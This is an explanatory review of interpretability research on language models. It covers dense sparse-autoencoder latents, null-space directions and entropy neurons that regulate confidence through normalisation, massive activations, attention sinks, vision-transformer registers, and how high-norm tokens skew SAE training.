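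Latent 7541 forms an antipodal pair with latent 2009. In one document, 7541 seemed to activate on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 seemed to activate on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. In pairs like this, the active latent often changed when the text's main topic or entity changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair's direction works like a register, a storage slot that records which of the current document's topics is active. The same direction would then stand for different topics in different documents.

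They tested this by steering, which means changing the residual stream while the model writes and seeing how the text changes. The experiment had four steps for each pair of latents:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of text, ending after a newline, and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent had fired.
2. The model wrote one continuation without steering.
3. It wrote two more, one steered towards each latent. For these, the researchers removed the pair's subspace from the residual stream at the last token and added the chosen latent's direction, at twice the strength it had earlier in the same text.
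4. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether this was unclear.

Unsteered continuations often favour one topic already, so counting every match would overstate the effect of steering. Sun and colleagues counted only the cases where steering changed the judge's verdict, and calculated the share that changed in the intended direction. Steering that merely disturbed the text would probably change verdicts about equally often in each direction, so a score near 50% would be little evidence that the method works. One pair in layer 13 scored 81.5%, and one in layer 12 scored 76.5%.

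They also asked the judge to compare the continuations with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other documents. They report results for the 11 pairs with the best flip scores, all in layers 12 to 17. The judge answered "unclear" in 2.4% to 5.1% of cases when the phrases came from the same document, and in 53.1% to 79.8% when they came from other documents.

The flips are good evidence that the model uses these directions, because changing the value changes what the model writes about. The "unclear" rates are weaker evidence that a direction's meaning depends on the document. A continuation shares people, places and vocabulary with the text before it, so the judge can easily match it with phrases from that text. Phrases from unrelated documents will look unlike the continuation whatever the latent represents. The judge would therefore answer "unclear" more often for those phrases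 even if the latent had one fixed meaning that was too abstract for the judge to recognise.

The published examples could fit a direction with a general meaning, such as one that separates background information from current events. Casino facts and healthcare could fall on one side, and the search for a buyer and the press conference on the other. Sun and colleagues list ten cross-document explanations of latent 7541, at least four of which mention specific named things. The explanations may roughly describe a real general property, or they may just be what a language model writes when its examples have little in common. Sun and colleagues accept that a general but uninterpretable feature is difficult to rule out.

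The experiment also doesn't identify a mechanism. If the model binds a topic to one end of a direction, some components must make the assignment when the topic appears, and later ones must use it. Steering bypasses the first step and shows only the final effect of the second. Other research has found vectors, called binding IDs, that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together. Sun and colleagues mention this work as a possible parallel but don't claim that their latents take part in that kind of binding.

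### From early to late layers

The classes appear at different depths. Dense latents in the early layers mostly describe the current token and its place in the text, those in the middle layers seem to follow topics, and those in the final layers control the output. Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by each layer's latents with a density above 0.2. They measured the principal angles between the subspaces for every pair of layers, where 0° means a shared direction and 90° means orthogonal directions, and summarized each pair by its median angle.

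Three clusters of layers emerged. Layers 0 to 4 share much of their dense subspace, and so do layers 10 to 22, but the two groups differ. The last few layers differ strongly from all the earlier ones, which fits the fact that alphabet and null-space latents appear just before the model's output. The same clusters appeared when the researchers lowered the density threshold to 0.1, although the layers overlapped less.

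As a control, they repeated the measurement with 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents from each layer and found angles near 90° everywhere. This is weak evidence that sparse features change between layers, because two random samples of 100 from dictionaries of 16,384 would rarely contain matching latents. The angles would be large even if every sparse feature persisted from layer to layer. A fairer control would match each sparse latent with its closest counterpart in the other layer. The clusters among the dense latents are still real, but it is unclear whether dense features persist across more layers than sparse ones.

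Across layers, the number of dense latents changes less than what they encode. Sun and colleagues measured the share of latents above several density thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.3. At each threshold, the share is very stable from layer 5 until it rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, it spikes briefly at the two lowest thresholds, largely because of latents related to parts of speech. The researchers attribute these spikes to chance variation between SAEs, since the spikes disappear at higher thresholds.

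### The latents without an explanation

The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents overall, but probably a larger share in the final layer. Alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents there and null-space latents make up 40%, so together they cover about 60% if the two classes hardly overlap.

The taxonomy also rests mainly on one model with about two billion parameters, and on SAEs with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer. Sun and colleagues did not classify the dense latents of GPT-2 small. The results from larger models each cover only one or two classes.

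Different text might reveal other classes of dense latents, because a latent's density depends on the corpus. A latent for a language that is rare in the corpus will look sparse no matter how often it fires in that language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) measures activity separately for each language. It searches the SAEs of a model's MLPs for latents that are specific to one language and fire on more than 10% of tokens in that language's corpus. The usual density threshold would miss many of these in a mostly English sample.

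Some of the remaining dense latents may be the noisy mixtures that Sun and colleagues suspect, which would fire whenever any of several unrelated sparse features is present. An SAE's settings can also make dense latents far more common. When Gao and colleagues let SAEs for GPT-2 small use 512 active latents per token, close to the model's 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning something close to their principal components and using them on most tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model in which 10.18% of the latents fired on more than 90% of tokens. The Gemma Scope SAEs are much sparser than these, so their dense latents probably have a different origin.

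The tests in the taxonomy can't separate noisy mixtures from real dense features that nobody has thought to test for. Each test checks for a property that the researchers thought of in advance, so a latent that fails all of them could be a noisy mixture or a quantity that the model uses on every token.

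## How does a model adjust its confidence through directions that barely affect its predictions?

Null-space latents are the largest class of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, and among the hardest to interpret. They fire on text with no clear pattern, and they mostly promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Their directions have almost no direct effect on the next-token scores. Some of them still change the model's confidence, because the model normalises its final vector before computing the scores.

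### The unembedding matrix and its near-null space

The softmax function turns the scores that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces into probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, $W_U$ has 50,257 rows, one for each token, and 768 columns, one for each dimension of the residual stream. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors it as

$$W_U = U \Sigma V^T.$$

The columns $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of $V$ are perpendicular unit directions in the residual stream, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d$. Adding a vector of length $a$ along $v_j$ changes the scores by a vector of length $a\sigma_j$. If $\sigma_j$ is close to zero, even a long vector along $v_j$ barely changes any score. The directions with the smallest singular values span the near-null space.

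In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with hardly any effect. There is no obvious reason for this near-null space to exist, since a matrix with far more rows than columns could easily use every direction. They suspect that dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, encourages it. When they compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. Models trained without dropout may still have a near-null space, but it would probably be less distinct.

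### How extra length lowers confidence

Before the model applies $W_U$, a normalisation step divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the vector's entries, a quantity proportional to the vector's length. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned shift, but the argument is much the same.

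Let $n$ be a unit direction in the near-null space, and write the final vector as $x = r + c\,n$, where $r$ is perpendicular to $n$. With the normalisation's learned scaling folded into $W_U$, the scores are

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{d}\; W_U x}{\|x\|} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\; W_U r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + c^2}}.$$

The value $c$ has almost no effect on the numerator because $W_U n$ is close to zero, but it stays in the denominator. Increasing the size of $c$ therefore shrinks all the scores by the same factor.

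Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, $r$ has length 10, and $c = 0$ gives the scores $(2, 1, 0)$. The softmax gives the first token a probability of 67%. The entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out the probabilities are and is about 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a neuron sets $c$ to 17.3, the length of $x$ doubles to $\sqrt{100 + 300} = 20$, and the scores halve to $(1, 0.5, 0)$. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 51%. The entropy rises to about 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for three tokens.

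Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 lengthens the vector by only 0.5%, while raising it from 17 to 18 lengthens it by 4.4%. A model can therefore control its confidence more finely if $c$ is already large on a typical token, raising it to become less confident and lowering it to become more confident. Because $c$ would then vary in both directions around its average, an SAE would probably represent it with an antipodal pair.

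### Does the model use these directions?

A near-null space could also be where useless components write, because their output does no harm there. Cancedda (2024) tested this in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* on the LLaMa2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" because they barely affect the result when a researcher interprets a vector by projecting it onto the vocabulary. In the 13B model, 256 of the 5,120 directions are dark.

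Cancedda split the singular vectors into 20 equal bands, removed selected bands from the model's activations, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts with 13,268 tokens. When Cancedda filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3 of the 13B model, the loss stayed high until the filter let the dark band through. Removing a quarter of all directions from the residual stream after layer 12, while keeping the dark band, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. So a direction's direct effect on the scores is a poor guide to its importance. Cancedda traced most of this importance to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content, but did not study confidence.

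### Entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues connected the near-null space to confidence by studying neurons in the final MLP. Earlier work had found a few neurons in GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but little effect on the scores. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so these neurons probably do something useful. They are called entropy neurons because changing their activation changes the entropy of the output much more than the ranking of the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues selected six in GPT-2 Small and found that all of them write almost entirely into the near-null space.

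They then measured how much of each neuron's effect depends on the normalisation. They fixed the neuron's activation at its average and recorded the absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the LayerNorm divisor recomputed (the total effect, TE) and once with it held at its original value (the direct effect, DE). The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

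The share of a neuron's effect that depends on the divisor is $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$. For entropy neurons, this share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and the first-generation Gemma 2B. Most of the effect in the Pythia and Gemma models remains when the divisor is fixed, so the derivation above describes only part of what their entropy neurons do.

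The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly and rose on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

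Repeated text is another case where a model can become too confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. On the second copy, capping the same neuron at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% for phrases repeated in natural text. Induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, appear to activate the neuron. When the researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4.

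Models can also adjust their confidence without the near-null space. The same study describes token frequency neurons, which directly raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies.

### Null-space latents in a sparse autoencoder

Entropy neurons are part of the model, but an SAE learns its directions from activations and has no access to the unembedding matrix. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reported that dense latents reconstruct part of an unembedding subspace that earlier work had linked to the model's internal computation. Sun and colleagues measured this for each latent as the share of its encoder direction $e_i$ that lies in the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values,

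$$\alpha_k(i) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_{d+1-j} \cdot e_i)^2}}{\|e_i\|}.$$

The score is 1 if the encoder direction lies entirely in this space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. With the paper's choice of $k = 10$, a random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would score about $\sqrt{10/2304} \approx 0.07$, so the cutoff of 0.2 is about three times the chance level. The paper's printed formula adds the projections without squaring them, which would give the two latents of an antipodal pair scores with opposite signs. Squaring them matches the paper's description of the score as a fraction of the norm.

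At layer 25, 99.6% of the 16,384 latents in the SAE scored below 0.2. Of the remaining 0.4%, roughly 60 latents, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE. This concentration is unlikely to be chance.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect confidence. They selected the latents with a score above 0.3, keeping one from each antipodal pair. For each, they fixed the residual stream's value along the latent's decoder direction at the value given by the SAE's bias, which removes variation along that direction from token to token. They measured the change in output entropy on 10,000 tokens and compared it with the change for 50 randomly chosen latents.

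Ablating some null-space latents changed the entropy much more than ablating random ones did. Removing latent 14325 had the largest effect and lowered the entropy. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm divisor frozen, as the derivation predicts if the direction mainly adds length. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its antipodal partner, latent 13748, was strongly correlated with output entropy.

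The comparison with random latents is weaker evidence than the frozen-divisor test. Almost all randomly chosen latents are sparse, and activations probably vary much less from token to token along their directions, so removing these latents would change little anyway. Dense latents outside the near-null space would have been a fairer control. The frozen-divisor test avoids this problem because it compares each latent with itself.

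Other null-space latents scored above 0.3 but had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may carry the attention sink signal. Cancedda's results give some reason to doubt this for the final layer, since in LLaMa2 13B the last few layers erase the vector that makes the first token a sink. Latents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 were not ablated, so they belong to the class only because of their geometry. The class therefore includes latents that are not known to control confidence, and the 40% figure is not an estimate of how many dense latents do.

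### Tests in other models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. It selected final-layer neurons that write mostly into the near-null space and have little effect on the spread of the scores. These made up between 0.7 and 2 in every thousand. In Llama-3-8B their output weights were smaller than those of other neurons, so entropy neurons do not always have the large weights that first drew attention to them in GPT-2. The boundary of the near-null space is partly a choice. Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 directions in GPT-2, while Stolfo and colleagues had used 12.

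One experiment tested whether entropy neurons discourage copying from the context. Each prompt stated something false and then repeated the start of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could answer from the context, from its own knowledge, or with something else. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average changed the type of answer on only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. In Llama-3-8B, Phi-1.5 and GPT-2, this was a larger change than at least 98% of random sets of neurons produced. The clearest shift was in Llama-3-8B, where 6.2% of the prompts that had received neither answer switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

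This experiment provides little evidence about confidence, because it recorded only the model's most likely answer. Dividing all the scores by the same number can't change which one is largest, so in a model with RMSNorm, such as Llama-3-8B, a changed answer must come from some other effect of the neurons. It may come from the small direct effect that near-null directions still have. These neurons' effect on the answer also depends heavily on the value at which they are fixed. When Tighidet and colleagues fixed them near the top of their observed range, 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers changed type.

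A more direct test is to remove the varying divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model to recover. For GPT-2 Medium, the final loss on web text was only about 0.03 higher than that of a control model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place. They then fixed each of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The derivation predicts this, because added length does nothing when the divisor is constant.

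The model without LayerNorm was also more confident than the original, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86. Its calibration error, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and its accuracy, rose to 0.034 from what was probably 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think that losing the entropy neurons doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, since the other layers also had to adapt to inputs of more variable size. Fine-tuning alone weakened the three neurons in the control model.

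The same study shows that interpretability methods can miss effects that act through the divisor. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's effect on the scores by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix while holding the divisor fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, and the error fell to zero once Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm. Tracing a circuit with a fixed divisor would therefore assign a latent like 14325 almost no direct influence on the output, even if the SAE had reconstructed it perfectly.

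## What are massive activations, attention sinks and register tokens for?

Massive activations are a few coordinates, on one or two tokens, that reach thousands of times the typical size and keep nearly the same value whatever the input text. They appear in the middle layers of most large language models. The normalisation that lets a near-invisible direction change a model's confidence also acts on them before every attention sublayer and MLP. The tokens that carry massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which many heads attend to regardless of content. Register tokens, which are blank tokens that designers add to a vision model's input, seem to play a similar role. All three matter for sparse dictionaries because they can account for most of the variance in the activations while carrying little information about the text.

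### How one token becomes a constant

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short prompt, at most four of the about 40,000 values in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream qualify at each layer. They are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or newline. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of".

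Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the huge values to the MLPs of one or two early layers. These MLPs multiply two projections of their input together, so their output is roughly quadratic in the input. For the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction $s$ dominates the quadratic:

$$\text{MLP}(\tilde{x})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

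where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised input, which has length $\sqrt{d}$, and $\theta$ is its angle to $s$. The gain $\lambda_k$ is very large for these coordinates. A token whose vector points along $s$ therefore gets huge values in all of them at once, in the fixed ratio of the gains, and other tokens get almost nothing.

The first token points along $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore one in every head, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the first position and found that more than 98% of them produced massive activations in all seven models they tested. The same items rarely did so at later positions. Periods and newlines can also point along $s$ because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads. One or a few late blocks then cancel the spike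 by writing the opposite values, which fits Cancedda's result for the last layers of LLaMa2 13B.

Normalisation turns these spikes into a constant. In one LLaMA2-7B example from Sun, Chen and colleagues, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to another, their ratios are 1.69 and 1.68. RMSNorm rescales each 4,096-dimensional vector to length 64, which turns both pairs into about 55 and 33, although the first pair was more than three times larger. A coordinate of 0.5 on the first token shrinks to about 0.01. The next sublayer therefore receives almost the same vector from both tokens, even if their content was very different.

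### Where attention goes when a head has nothing to move

An attention head gives each available token $j$ a score $s_j$, which measures how well the token's key matches the current token's query. It turns the scores into weights and adds up the tokens' value vectors:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j.$$

Attention weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head cannot switch off by giving every token zero weight. Xiao et al. (2023) proposed this as the reason for sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When no token is a good match, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

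If a head attends to 1,000 ordinary tokens, each with a score of 0, its output is the average of their value vectors, which is mostly noise. Adding a sink with a score of 10 gives the sink $e^{10}/(e^{10}+1000)$, or about 96%, of the weight. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output shrinks to about 1/23 of that average. When a relevant token with a score of 14 appears, it gets 98% of the weight, and the head writes its value almost unchanged. The sink therefore keeps the head's output small unless a token matches strongly enough.

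*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the special token that begins every sequence. In the paper's example, the beginning token's value vector has the smallest norm and the apostrophe's has the largest.

Attention sinks are common and depend little on the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token was above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had one, and 91% still did when the input was a random sequence of tokens. But the share fell to zero when the input was a single token repeated many times, because models like LLaMA3 give identical tokens identical vectors, so every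 copy has massive activations and none stands out.

Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B predicts text far worse when it can no longer attend to the sink. To process a 65,000-token book with limited memory, they let the model attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity rose to 5,158. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens. When they kept the first four tokens of the book along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words in them hardly mattered.

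### Competing explanations

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations are learned biases, constants that the model adds regardless of input. They tested this in LLaMA2-7B by editing the massive activations at the layer where these first appear. Setting four of them to zero made the perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages over many texts left the perplexity at 5.47 and the accuracy at 69%, so the model's performance depends on their presence but not on their variation from text to text.

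They also found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. To test whether models learn massive activations to get this constant vector, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, independent of the text. This model performed as well as the ordinary one and had no massive activations.

Gu and colleagues tested the two parts of this bias separately: the key, which can absorb unused attention weight, and the value, which adds a constant to the output. In models with about 60 million parameters, they added a learned key to each head and fixed its value at zero. Sinks then formed on the extra key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, and the loss hardly changed. Adding only a learned value left the sinks where they were. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value vector, the sinks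 moved back to the first token, presumably because the head could no longer use the key without changing its output. The heads therefore need a place to put attention weight with little effect on their output, and the added constant seems incidental.

The same study tested the softmax argument by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight independently between 0 and 1. The share of heads with sinks fell from 18% to 0.4% by an equivalent measure, and massive activations almost vanished. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, sinks came back in 30% of heads. At one billion parameters, the sigmoid model had sinks in only 2.5% of heads, compared with 45% for softmax, although its validation loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07). Sinks thus depend heavily on the requirement that weights sum to one.

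Barbero and colleagues ask why it helps for so many heads to be silent. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. They call this over-mixing. To measure it, they consider how much a small change to the input vector of token $i$ can change the final vector of token $j$. They derive an upper limit on this sensitivity,

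$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ bounds how strongly one layer can amplify a change, and each path multiplies together the attention weights that connect $i$ to $j$ through the layers. Weight on a sink is weight taken away from these paths.

The limit grows with depth, the number of heads and the length of the context, so larger models and longer contexts should need more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks barely appeared with a context of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones, although all the models reached a similar loss. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention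 on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

This evidence is consistent with the over-mixing explanation but doesn't rule out others. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, which ignores how a change in one token alters them. Gu and colleagues compared several other model families and found that sinks grew with model size only in Pythia. The most direct experiment is also hard to interpret. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread further when they left out the beginning token. But leaving out that token can damage a model in other ways. In their own small models, trained with the token always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

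The three explanations are compatible. Softmax forces an idle head to put its attention weight somewhere, idle heads may be useful partly because they limit over-mixing, and the bias account describes how a model builds a good place for the weight. If this combined explanation is right, a model with another way to keep its heads idle should train well without sinks.

### Registers in vision models

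A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each one as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found bright spots in uninformative background areas of several such models' attention maps. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, they traced the spots to the 2.37% of patch tokens whose output vectors were longer than 150, while most were shorter than 100. These tokens became distinct from the others around layer 15 of 40. They emerged about a third of the way through training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred on patches that looked like their neighbours, which a model could overwrite without losing much information.

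Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual tokens to find out what the long vectors contain. A token's position in the image was harder to recover from the long vectors (23% accuracy) than from the others (42%), but the long vectors were much better for classifying the whole image. A classifier of aircraft types scored 79% when given one randomly chosen long vector per image and 17% when given an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store and process global information. They then added four learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end, and the long patch vectors disappeared. In one size of DINOv2, ImageNet classification accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and a method for finding objects without supervision improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark.

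Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret the same phenomenon differently. They took DINOv2 models trained with registers and replaced every register vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which should destroy any information the registers carried about individual images. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by no more than 0.2 points in three smaller ones. For this task, at least, the registers work as constants. The two results are compatible, because a classifier can find information in a vector that the model itself doesn't use, and the long patch vectors in a model without registers may do more than registers do.

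Xiao and colleagues tested a similar idea in language models with 160 million parameters by putting the same learned token at the start of every training text. When such a model could attend only to that token and the latest 1,023, its perplexity was 18.01. An ordinary model needed more than one initial token to come close. Registers may not require retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to remove the long vectors from an existing vision model by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

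### Models that train without sinks

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head an explicit way to stay silent. They multiply its output $o$ by a gate that depends on the current token's vector $x$,

$$o' = o \odot \sigma(W_\theta\, x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A head can now close its gate when it has nothing to add. They compared versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, which uses about 2.5 billion parameters on each token, after training on 400 billion tokens.

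Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-style models with seven billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, but changed the normalisation instead of the attention. The table shows both sets of results. The sink column gives the average share of attention on the first token for the gated models, and the share of heads that have a sink for the others. Neither the sink figures nor the perplexities are comparable between the two studies.

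| Study | Model | Largest activation | Sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | Standard attention | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| | Gate on each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| | Gate on the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| | Output gate that cannot close below one half | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Standard normalisation | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
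| | Extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| | The same, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| | A tanh function in place of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The output gate removes most of the sink and improves the predictions, so a good model doesn't need sinks. The most informative variant is a gate whose value cannot fall below one half. It adds the same kind of flexibility but can never turn a head off, and the sink stays almost as strong as without a gate, as the off-switch explanation predicts. This variant also shows that part of the gain in perplexity is unrelated to sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute that part to the extra nonlinearity.

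Models can also form attention sinks without massive activations. Gating the value vectors or changing the normalisation removes most of the massive activations, but many heads keep their sinks. With the tanh function, sinks become more common. Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined this model's attention patterns and found that it still used the first token as a stable reference point, without the huge values. Massive activations therefore seem to be one convenient way to build a sink in models that normalise the input to each sublayer. Their size matters little in itself. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 34%.

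Other work from 2026 is consistent with this separation, though the evidence is thinner. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a gate halved the largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2, without a matching fall in the sink. Both values are below the threshold of 100 that Sun, Chen and colleagues set, so they may be weak evidence about massive activations in large models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which weakening the training gradients that pass through the value vectors suppressed massive activations, but sinks persisted.

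That experiment suggests that sinks may help to cause massive activations during training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers a possible explanation: because many later tokens attend to the sink, their gradients all pass through it, and this concentration may push its activations to extreme values. In a trained model, the massive activation appears in an early layer and the sinks in later ones. This is compatible with the explanation, since a model need not learn two things in the order it computes them.

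Some large values remain even in models without sinks. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, which has learned sink keys, and Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. Neither has massive activations, and the largest activation in Qwen3-Next is only 38.5. But in both models, a few fixed coordinates, which the researchers call residual sinks, are larger than the rest on most tokens.

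They think residual sinks work by increasing the divisor in RMSNorm, much as entropy neurons do. After dividing, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which can be as low as 0.006 for the sink coordinates, compared with an average of about 1. A sink coordinate therefore counts fully in the divisor but contributes almost nothing afterwards.

To test whether models depend on the large values, Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models while capping every activation. An ordinary model failed to train with a cap of 100. A model with gated attention trained even with a cap of 10, although its loss was 0.003 higher. When they also added a gate after each normalisation step, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. So the models can do without the large values if they have another way to rescale.

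The two groups got different results when they replaced normalisation with a tanh function. Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a model as good as the original, while Qiu, Huang and colleagues got a loss 0.26 higher. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but their tanh model converged only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline. Normalisation may matter mainly because it allows faster training.

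### What high-norm tokens do to a sparse dictionary

An SAE's training loss adds up squared errors, so a vector's influence grows with the square of its length. The LLaMA2-7B token with spikes of 2,622 and 1,547 has a length of about 3,040 and a squared length of about 9.3 million. If an ordinary token has a length of 40, its squared length is 1,600, and the spiked token accounts for about 85% of the total squared length in a context of 1,024 tokens. This is consistent with the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan measured in the middle layers.

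Training a dictionary on such data gives the spiked token too much weight. An error of 1.3% in that token's length adds as much to the loss as missing an ordinary token completely. Training will therefore adjust the dictionary to make small corrections to one token that carries almost no information about the text.

The usual metrics become misleading too. In the example, a dictionary that reproduced the spiked token exactly and returned a fixed average for every other token would have an FVU of about 0.15, which looks respectable even though the dictionary would have described none of the text. Halving the error on every ordinary token would then lower the FVU by only a few points. Comparing FVU between layers or models is also unsafe if only one of them has massive activations.

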